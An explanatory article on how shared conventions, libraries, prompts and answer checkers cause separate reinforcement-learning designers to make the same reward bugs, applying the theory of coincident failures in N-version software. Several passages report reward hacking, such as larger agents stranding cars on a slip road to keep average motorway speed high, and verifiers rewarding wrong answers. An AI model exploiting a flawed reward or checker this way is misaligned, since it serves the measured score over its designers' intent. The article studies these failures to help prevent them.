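# Shared conventions, libraries and templates as common causes of reward bugs in reinforcement learning

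## What a reward bug is and what reward designers share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to maximise the total reward. A designer writes the rule that produces these numbers. The system has a reward bug if the rule, or the code around it, sets an objective other than the one the designer intended.

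Designers who work separately can end up with the same reward bug. Suppose two engineers, each training a simulated robot to walk, copy the reward from a walking example in Gymnasium, a free library of practice tasks, and change only the parts specific to their own robot. The example is meant to add a fixed bonus on every step while the robot is "healthy", which roughly means upright, but the version they copied also gives the bonus to unhealthy robots. Both robots therefore collect it even on the step in which they fall over. A colleague who checked only the lines each engineer wrote would find nothing wrong.

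The engineers in this example are invented, but the fault is real. Farama's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a release announcement from the foundation that maintains the library, lists fixes to the bonus and to a contact-force penalty that had always come out as 0. The example belongs to a family of robot tasks first released in 2016, which Farama estimates has appeared in "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers. Not all of those papers used an affected robot or version, so the estimate is an upper limit on how many the faults could have affected.

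### A gridworld of twelve cells

A small example is enough to define the terms. A delivery robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor three cells high and four cells wide. It must carry a parcel to a door in the top-right corner. The cell diagonally next to the start is an open stairwell.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's cell. An *action* is a move of one cell up, down, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward function* takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. In this example, the number is −0.04 for an ordinary move, +1 for the move that reaches the door and −1 for the move into the stairwell. Reaching the door or the stairwell ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task.

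The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the door takes five moves and has a return of −0.04 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561, or about 0.52. A route with two wasted moves has a return of about 0.34, and the two-move walk into the stairwell has a return of −0.94. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return ("expected" because most tasks involve chance). In this grid, that policy takes the robot straight to the door, as the designer intended.

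Suppose the penalty for an ordinary move is 1 instead of 0.04. This is also a common choice, and it seems like a stronger incentive for speed. The return of the shortest route to the door drops to −2.78, while that of the stairwell drops only to −1.90, so the best policy is now to drive into the stairwell at once. Once the penalty passes about 0.64, a quick fall gives a higher return than the longer route to the door, even though no sign is wrong and no term is missing. Two designers who had both picked up the habit of penalizing each move by 1 would both end up with robots that drive into the stairwell.

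### The true objective and the reward

The *true objective* is what the designer wants achieved, which here is for the robot to bring the parcel to the door soon and stay intact. The reward stands in for this objective. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the relation between the two through rankings of policies. A performance metric J assigns each policy π a score J(π), the average score of the episodes the policy produces, and so ranks all policies. When an episode's score is its return, the reward function determines the ranking. The designer already has a ranking of their own in mind, even if only a vague one.

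The sizes of the individual rewards therefore matter only through the ranking of policies they produce. Doubling every reward in the gridworld leaves this ranking unchanged, and adding rewards through potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policies the same. Problems arise when the reward ranks a policy at the top that the designer would have ranked near the bottom.

Such a disagreement can go unnoticed for a long time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated tasks, using nine rewards that deliberately differed from the true one. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell. In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars at a motorway junction and had to let them merge. Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks, trained on the same reward, stopped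 their own cars on the slip road, which kept the average speed on the motorway high but left the passengers in those cars stranded. The reward had the same bug in both cases, but only the more capable agents exploited it, a behaviour researchers call *reward hacking*. A reward that several teams have used without complaint may therefore still contain a bug, which all of them would share.

### Three places where a bug can sit

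Some bugs are in the written formula, where a careful reader could find them. For example, the motorway reward measures average speed, although the designer cares about the time people spend commuting.

The formula can also be right while the number that reaches the learner is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes such a bug in *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further for a particular purpose. A code cleanup flipped the sign of the reward, so the algorithm optimized for the worst text it could find. A flipped reward normally produces gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty on drifting away from the original model, and the output was instead "maximally bad", in the researchers' words. They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only once it had finished.

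In other systems a test produces the reward, as is usual in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program called the *verifier* marks a language model's answer as right or wrong. Xin (2026) found in *Where the Verifier Fails* that a widely used answer checker accepts a mathematical expression but rejects the same expression with a full stop after it. A verifier can just as easily accept a wrong answer. One of the short, deliberately faulty verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) takes the first number in a response as the answer, so a wrong final answer passes if the right number appears earlier.

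Distinguishing these places is useful because a search in one can miss a bug in another. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes two examples, both on a grid with small and large treasures. The first cuts the value of a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which makes it sensible to stay near the small treasures. The second leaves the values alone but adds reward clipping, a common practice that forces every reward into a fixed range before the algorithm uses it. Here, clipping erases the difference between a large treasure and a small one. Someone who reads the list of treasure values will find the first bug but miss the second. Bugs also spread in different ways, since formulas are passed on in books and papers, delivery code in libraries, and tests in evaluation packages.

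### The shared inputs

A *shared input* is anything that several reward designers rely on. Designers encounter five kinds, roughly in this order: teaching, formulas, inherited reward code, the environment interface and the test harness.

Reward designers may share what they were taught before they start any particular project. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, give a gridworld-style reward of −0.04 per step with +1 and −1 at the end, the same numbers as in the grid above. *Reinforcement Learning for an Efficient and Effective Malware Investigation* (2024) also uses −0.04, in a simulated environment for tracing malicious software. The match does not prove that the number came from teaching examples, though nothing about tracing malware suggests that particular value. Gaps in courses may do more harm than the examples they teach. By Knox and colleagues'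 count, the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric is given. University lectures draw on the same book, and Hahsler's *Reward Engineering* uses one of the book's later sections as its main source.

Formulas are the standard expressions and habits that designers start from when writing a reward, such as a weighted sum, a bonus at the goal, or clipping. Language models now write some rewards, and they get their formulas from the prompt. The prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026) suggests squeezing rewards into a fixed range with an exponential function and adding a bonus for reaching the goal, and it warns that wrong bounds may keep the algorithm from the best policy. The prompt in *RDA* (2026) prescribes scaling each component to between 0 and 1, adding the components up with weights, and giving one large reward on success. Neither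 recipe is an error in itself, but each gives rewards for unrelated tasks the same shape. If that shape is wrong for some class of tasks, the rewards for all tasks in that class will share the error.

Both engineers had inherited their reward code. The spread of such code is fairly easy to trace because copying leaves marks. Farama's documentation for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, describes a health bonus given if "the ant" is healthy, but the Ant is a different, four-legged robot in the same library. *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, from a separate library called MushroomRL, names Gymnasium as the model for its Ant. Farama's *ma ant* documents a multi-agent version of the Ant in which every agent receives the Gymnasium reward unchanged. A copy need not carry over every fault, and MushroomRL's Ant adds the bonus only when the robot is healthy. A fault can also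 lie outside the reward code. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a public bug report on GitHub, users traced the missing contact forces to a newer version of the physics simulator. One of them pointed out that the reward now differed between simulator versions and asked whether this was intentional.

The *environment interface* is the set of functions through which the task and the learning algorithm exchange states, rewards and the signal that an episode is over. Its conventions determine things that designers may never have considered, such as whether running out of time counts as the same kind of ending as falling. Isaac Lab, a framework for robot learning, also supplies ready-made reward terms. One of them, defined in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, penalises every ending except a time-out and adds up the causes, so a robot that meets two ending conditions at once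 is penalised twice. A designer may well want this, but anyone who switches the term on gets this behaviour even if they don't want it.

The last thing reward designers share is the *test harness*, the code that runs a system's output against tests and reports pass or fail. Xin gave four answer checkers correct answers in slightly different notation, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two teams that install the same checker inherit the same wrong rejections, unless they configure it differently. Two settings of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

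### Errors that come from the task

Designers can also make the same mistake when they share only the problem. Pan and colleagues observe that real tasks have many aims, which often conflict, and that designers fall back on whatever they can measure or optimise. In their example, a recommender system is meant to serve its users' well-being, but that is hard to measure, so engineers count clicks or hours watched instead. Two companies with no textbook, library or employee in common could both choose these measures.

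A shared input and a hard task are both *common causes*, single factors that raise the chance of error for several designers at once. They can be told apart by asking whether the error would remain if the designers had started from different materials. The stairwell error disappears as soon as one of them has learned to penalize each move by 0.04 instead of 1, so the taught habit caused it. But if the parcel is fragile and the robot has no sensor for jolts, every designer will struggle to penalize rough handling, whichever course they took. The distinction matters because correcting a library fixes the reward for everyone who installs the update, while no similar correction exists for a missing sensor.

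In real cases, a common difficulty is often hard to separate from common habits. In driving, much of what matters, above all whether the car arrived, is known only at the end of the trip, so designers are tempted to reward behaviour along the way, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed had done this. The count alone doesn't show whether the difficulty or shared habits led to these rewards. Teaching seems unlikely to be the cause, because the standard textbooks that Knox and colleagues cite advise designers to reward the outcome and leave the method to the agent. Either that advice was too brief to overcome the difficulty of the task, or researchers copied rewards from one another's studies.

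### Why agreement between designers can mislead

Designers often take agreement as a sign that a reward is right, because two people who arrived at the same reward separately seem unlikely to have made the same mistake. This inference is good when they really did work separately, but it weakens as a shared mistake becomes more likely. If the two engineers with the walking robots compared their code, they would find identical health bonuses, and each would probably feel reassured.

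Reward designers can hardly count on the training run to correct their mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that designers cannot in general detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts from what they observe during training with it. In Ray's small experiments, a simple search that kept whichever arithmetic answers a faulty verifier rewarded reached an average reward of 0.967, while a stricter verifier passed only 15.4% of the same answers. The stricter verifier exposed the gap because it did not have the fault, whereas a second copy of the faulty verifier would have agreed with the first on every answer.

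## How a shared cause makes separate designers fail together

Agreement between designers counts for most when their errors are *statistically independent*, which means that learning that one designer has failed leaves the probability that the other has failed where it was. For two events A and B this means P(B | A) = P(B), where the bar stands for "given that", or equivalently:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

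If two designers each get the reward wrong on one task in ten and their errors are independent, both get it wrong on one task in a hundred.

Engineers relied on independence of this kind in *N-version programming*, a method for safety-critical software. Several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a voter compares the outputs so that a majority of correct programs can overrule a faulty one. The mathematics of coincident failures grew largely out of attempts to work out how much this method improves reliability.

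### How independent errors become correlated

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) illustrates the problem with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. For someone who knows the condition, the tosses are independent, and the probability of two tails is 0.16 or 0.36. Someone who knows only that the two conditions are equally likely will give each coin a 0.5 probability of tails. For that person, the probability of two tails is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26, whereas independence would give 0.25.

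Neither coin affects the other, but if the first lands tails, the 0.6 condition probably holds, which raises the probability that the second lands tails from 0.5 to 0.52.

Designers who copy the same code template are like the coins. If an engineer already knows that the template is faulty, one designer's failure gives no further reason to expect the next designer to fail. The errors are *conditionally independent*, which means independent given the state of the shared input. But if the engineer does not know whether the template is sound, the first failure is evidence that it is faulty, which makes the other designers' failure more likely. Failures are also correlated in statistics that cover many projects, if the template was faulty in some and sound in others.

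*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives a mechanical example. An emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough on its own. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for all pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail than it is on average.

### Eckhardt and Lee's result

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation starts from a population of programmers and a set of inputs. For rewards, the programmers are designers and the inputs are cases, where a case can be a task that needs a reward or a situation that arises within a task. Let θ(x) be the proportion of designers who get case x wrong. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the *intensity* of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty.

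Pick two designers at random, each without regard to the other. On a given case x, the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because they are independent once the case is given. Cases differ, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over the cases, weighted by how often each one comes up. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, Var θ = E[θ²] − (E θ)². Rearranged, this gives the result:

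P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

Here (E θ)² is the probability that two designers would fail together if their failures were independent, and Var θ is the excess. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every case that can occur. Otherwise, designers picked in this way fail together more often than independent failures would coincide.

Dividing by E θ gives the probability that a second designer has failed when the first is known to have failed:

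P(second fails | first fails) = E θ + Var θ / E θ

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the correlation between two designers' failures is ρ = Var θ / (E θ (1 − E θ)).

When some inputs are much harder than others, programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an invented case with five possible inputs. An input that every program handles correctly occurs 99% of the time, and most failures come from two rare inputs, on which 60% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

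Milder variation in difficulty across inputs also makes voting less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers to fail. If errors were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but the actual reduction is only about two. On inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

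The formula applies regardless of why θ varies. Many designers can fail on the same case because it is hard, or because a library they all import mishandles it. An excess of joint failures is therefore evidence of a common cause, but it does not show whether correcting a shared input would remove the excess.

### Five designers and one template

If five designers each err on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, all five err on the same case with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

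Suppose all five use the same template, it misleads all of them on 8% of cases, and each designer still errs on 10% of cases overall. On the other 92%, each errs independently with a probability of 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. All five now err together on about 8% of cases, which is 8,000 times as often as under independence, although each designer is as reliable as before. A majority vote would also be wrong about 8% of the time.

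In the formula, θ is 1 on 8% of cases and about 0.022 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is about 0.0704, so the correlation between any two designers is 0.0704 / 0.09, or about 0.78.

The correlation can be turned into an *effective number* of designers. Score each designer 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and average the scores of N designers. If one score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. An average over n independent designers would have variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives:

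n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For five designers with a correlation of ρ = 0.78, the effective number of independent designers, n, is about 1.2. Adding more designers hardly helps, because n cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.3 here.

The 8% is a severe assumption, because it means that 80% of each designer's errors come from the shared template. Reliability engineers call this proportion the *β-factor*, and Littlewood cites earlier work on hardware that had data only for values between 0.07 and 0.4. A template that misleads everyone on 1% of cases corresponds to a β-factor of 0.1, near the bottom of that range.

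| | Independent errors | Template misleads all on 1% of cases | Template misleads all on 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer errs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A second errs, given that the first has | 10% | 18% | 80% |
| All five err | 0.001% | 1% | 8% |
| Correlation between two designers | 0 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Effective number of designers | 5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Even the milder template makes a unanimous error 1,000 times as likely as it would be under independence. All five designers are wrong at once 1% of the time, as often as two independent designers would be. The effective number is higher, at 3.7, because it describes the average error rate in a group rather than the chance of a unanimous error.

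### Designers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw every designer from the same population. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by allowing designers to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one designer uses method A and the other method B, then:

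P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to fail on the same cases, and negative when one tends to fail on cases the other handles well. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, designers who use different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all tasks are long and the other half are urgent. Designers from school A penalise every move. They get the reward wrong on 18% of long tasks, where an agent may score higher by giving up early, but on only 2% of urgent ones. Designers from school B reward only arrival at the goal. They get the reward wrong on 2% of long tasks and 18% of urgent ones, where a slow agent still receives the full reward. Both schools have an overall error rate of 10%. Two designers from the same school both err on 1.64% of tasks,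 while two from different schools both err on only 0.36%. If the two designers' errors were independent, the figure would be 1%.

Real methods may not complement each other so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the largest experiment of the time, and a negative one in data from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Mixing methods can still help when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If one method is much less reliable, though, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs, so an alternative method has to be reasonably reliable as well as different.

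### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment that found the positive correlation. It tested whether separately written programs fail independently, which mattered in practice because Airbus already used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

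Students in advanced computing classes wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

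The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They could consult any reference book, because separate companies might also use the same books. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a "gold" program, which had been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

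Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, or just under 1%. To find out what independence would predict, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate pᵢ. The probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way. Two or more then fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this comes to between 126 and 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

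The predicted number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (z = 100.51), and a z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

All the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so any habits shared by students at the same university do not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their own rates, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

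Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but these programs had to use a comparison function of limited precision. Near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes, so angles that differ noticeably can have cosines that the function treats as equal. Knight and Leveson had supplied this function to every programmer and required its use for all comparisons of real numbers, because small rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier experiment. They blamed the fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. But assuming that the two comparisons were equivalent caused failures only because precision was limited, and the supplied function had reduced it further.

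The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with the same mistake can therefore fail on different inputs. Failures from another fault overlapped much more. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. Several programmers forgot the 180-degree case, a mistake that involved no shared tool. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

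Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the high proportion of common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students did name surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off slips more readily than common misconceptions, leaving a higher proportion of common faults. If the second explanation is right, routine checks may reduce the number of bugs in a reward, but a larger share of those left will be bugs that other designers also have.

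### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the public criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years after their own first paper on the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

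Avizienis called the students' development process casual and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the acceptance tests only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than any rate the UCLA group had published. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that nobody had shown experimentally that stricter testing reduces related faults. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because the people who write tests overlook the same things as the programmers.

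The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six flight-control programs in six languages, where only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because independence concerns failures, and many of the faults that made their own programs fail together were in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

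Avizienis and Lyu objected that the launch problem was small, with a six-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA programs were small too, at around 1,300 lines, and that their own specification was short because they had deliberately left out advice on how to solve the problem. All the disputed experiments relied on students. Professionals might have done better, but one participant with more than ten years' experience wrote faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

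A replication is stronger evidence than most of these exchanges. In a study led by NASA, four universities produced 20 programs for an aircraft's inertial measurement system, using a method close to UCLA's. The group, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, accepts that designers cannot count on independence, but he questions whether the effect is usually as large as in the launch problem. That problem combines many conditions with a logical OR, so an error in one condition is often masked unless all the others are false. The same inputs expose masked errors in every program at once, which may make the problem something of a worst case. The NASA task allowed little of this masking, yet an average group of three voting programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program.

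The critics were right that the tenfold excess is specific to one problem and one way of working, and Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Separate versions can still improve reliability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three voting programs from the same set were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some individual programs. But the objections don't justify assuming that separate work produces independent failures.

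### What carries over to rewards

Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires only a population of designers, a set of cases and a way to tell failure from success, so it covers rewards as well as missile software. Like Knight and Leveson's students, reward designers consult shared references and use functions that somebody else supplies.

Failure is much harder to identify in rewards than in the launch programs, where the gold program supplied one agreed correct output for every input. Rewards rarely have such a standard. Two reward functions with different numbers can rank all policies the same way, like the gridworld reward and its double, while two companies can use an identical reward that suits only one company's aims. Counting matching lines or numbers therefore does not measure coincident failure. An investigator needs some account of what each designer wanted, and has to compare it with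 the behaviour that each reward favours.

Software engineers have a milder form of this problem, because two correct programs can disagree. In Bishop's railway signalling example, a program may correctly stop either of two trains to let the other pass. Engineers can agree in advance which train to stop, but reward designers often disagree about which outcomes are acceptable at all.

Reward design also differs from Knight and Leveson's experiment in the role of the specification. Their programmers worked from one that earlier use had cleared of errors, and Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from it. A reward function is itself a specification, since it states what the agent should achieve, and many common faults arise in writing specifications. Bishop describes a reactor-shutdown experiment in which specification errors made up only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10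 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. This is a reason to expect reward designers to share more errors than the 27 programmers did. But vague requirements can also lead people to make different errors. In another reactor experiment, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements, yet five of the faults appeared in only one program each and only two appeared in a pair of programs. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether reward designers make the same errors more or less often than programmers do.

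Reinforcement learning also differs in how situations arise. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and Knight and Leveson generated theirs that way. A fault that shows up on 71 inputs in a million will then rarely matter. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions largely determine which situations come up, and training pushes it towards those with high reward. If two designers have both assigned too much reward to the same rare situation, their agents may learn to seek it out and spend much of their time there. The rate of joint failure measured on randomly chosen situations can therefore be far lower than the rate for trained agents.

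## What textbooks and courses teach about writing rewards

Reward designers who learned from the same textbooks and courses can end up with the same bug in three ways. They may apply a *taught rule*, such as keeping rewards between −1 and 1, to tasks it wasn't meant for, where it may be wrong. They may use a *copied example* whose numbers suited a different task. Or they may all be unprepared for the same problem because of an *omission* in the material.

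Omissions from textbooks and courses are the hardest common causes to detect. An investigator comparing code can spot a copied number and can often recognise a rule from the form of a reward. But designers who never heard of a danger may write rewards that look nothing alike and still fail on the same case. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this counts as a joint failure, just as an identical mistake would.

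### The advice in the standard textbook

Knox and colleagues call Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018) the standard text. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) opens with the book's central advice on rewards, which is to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a program should receive a reward for winning but not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. They recommend putting hints about good play into the initial policy or *value function*, which is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each state. Experience can correct a bad initial estimate but not a bad reward, which the agent will keep maximising. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same advice in their standard textbook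 on artificial intelligence.

The advice is easy to follow in chess, where the rules define a win, but the designer of a household robot must first decide what success is and how to measure it. The four paragraphs that Knox and colleagues counted concern this harder case. In a later section, Sutton and Barto warn that well-meant rewards for subgoals can keep an agent from ever reaching the real goal. Their discussion of how designers find a reward mostly describes common practice, which is to train an agent, judge its behaviour, adjust the reward and try again.

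Booth and colleagues remark that Sutton and Barto don't follow their own advice in Dyna-Q+, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on simulated experience. To encourage exploration, Dyna-Q+ replaces the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant and τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the same action in the same state. The bonus rewards a way of behaving, retrying neglected actions, that is unrelated to the goal.

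The criticism is only partly fair. The bonus applies only to simulated practice, so it is part of the learning algorithm and doesn't change the task's own reward. Sutton and Barto also ask readers, in an exercise, whether the bonus could affect the choice of actions without changing the value estimates. But readers who skip the exercise still see an example in the standard textbook where adding a behavioural bonus to a reward improves results, and they may well remember the example longer than the rule.

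### Advice in practical guides and courses

A reward for the final outcome alone is often *sparse*, meaning the agent rarely receives anything but zero and may wander for a long time before it learns what to do. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) points out that rewards with the same optimal behaviour can differ in how fast an agent learns from them. Teachers therefore have a good practical reason to favour *dense* rewards, which give frequent feedback.

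Some textbooks and courses also use the reward to guide learning. Packt's *Engineering the reward function*, part of a practical textbook, describes a reward that reflects the designer's objective and leads the agent to it. *Practical RL*, a set of course notes from spring 2024, states that "dense rewards are generally preferred", then warns of the "cobra effect", in which an incentive makes the original problem worse.

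ML-Agents is a toolkit from the game engine company Unity for training agents in games and simulations. In version 4.0 of its guide, *Learning Environment Design Agents* gives the general advice to reward results rather than actions that might lead to them. Its list of best practices then recommends a reward of +0.1 for forward velocity in locomotion tasks. This recommendation fits the general advice if the purpose of the task is to move forward, but contradicts it if the agent is supposed to reach a particular place, because forward velocity is then only a means.

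Two university lectures cover reward design at more length. Hahsler teaches several techniques for making rewards denser, along with their risks. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, given at the University of Texas at Austin in spring 2024, focuses on the ways a reward can differ from what its designer wants.

| | Sutton and Barto (second edition, 2018) | Unity (version 4.0) | Hahsler (undated) | Knox (spring 2024) |
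|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | −1 in a maze | −0.05 until the task is complete | Not covered | −1 until the goal |
| Reward scale | Exercises on adding a constant | −1 to 1 between decisions | Keep shaping from overwriting the true reward | Rescaling is safe, clipping may not be |
| Discounting | Keeps returns finite in endless tasks | Not covered in the advice on rewards | Appears in formulas, with no advice on choosing it | Separate factors for task and algorithm |
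| Shaping | Prefer initial value estimates | Reward results, but also forward velocity | Potential-based shaping, milestones, curiosity | Keep it apart from the true reward |
| Checking | Judge the trained agent and adjust | Control the agent by hand and watch the reward | Recognise shortcuts in learned behaviour | Compare the reward's ranking with people's |

### A penalty of −1 per step

In Sutton and Barto's maze example, the agent receives −1 for every time step until it escapes, to make it hurry. Knox uses the same reward in a gridworld and explains that it works because, without discounting, the return is the negative of the time to the goal, so the best policy has the shortest average time.

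He contrasts it with two rewards that may look just as sensible. One gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other. An agent can then collect +1 on every second move by stepping back and forth forever, so it has no incentive to reach the goal. The other gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other. This works only as long as the designer knows which moves are right. If someone moves the goal, the reward still favours the old route.

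The −1 reward suits these mazes because the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal. Knox gives the general condition, which is that adding the same constant to every reward is guaranteed not to change the best policies if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end in success or failure usually don't meet this condition. Sutton and Barto also raise the point in an exercise, where they ask whether adding a constant would change a task such as running a maze. If a student copies the −1 into a grid with an open stairwell, the agent can also end the episode by falling, so the reward may no longer suit the task.

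An early Unity guide, *Best Practices*, recommended a penalty of −0.1 per step for tasks that the agent should finish quickly. By version 0.10.1, Unity's *Learning Environment Best Practices* had halved the penalty and added that completing the task should end the episode. Otherwise, the agent would keep receiving the penalty after it had succeeded. Version 4.0 keeps both changes.

The recommendation still doesn't account for episodes that end in failure. In one of Unity's examples, the agent loses 0.005 per step and 1 if it falls off the playing surface, so an agent that cannot find its target loses more by wandering for over 200 steps than by falling immediately. At the recommended penalty of −0.05 per step, the threshold drops to 20 steps.

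A question on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, shows the risk of penalizing an agent for each step. In *ML agent not learning a relatively simple task*, 3Dave had set the penalty per step to 1 divided by the maximum number of steps, so that the penalties over a full episode would add up to 1. Another user suggested that an agent unable to find the target would do best to fall off the platform as fast as possible. That is one user's diagnosis of one program, and the target may simply have been too hard to find. But capping the total penalty doesn't remove the incentive to fall if falling brings a smaller penalty than staying.

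### A bonus for reaching the goal

A reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to the probability of winning, provided the agent can collect the 1 only once per episode and the return is undiscounted.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every route out has a return of 1, however long it is, which gives it no incentive to escape quickly. The same reward works well in another of their mazes, where a discount factor of 0.95 makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one. A designer who copies the reward from the second maze without the discount factor will have the same problem as in the exercise.

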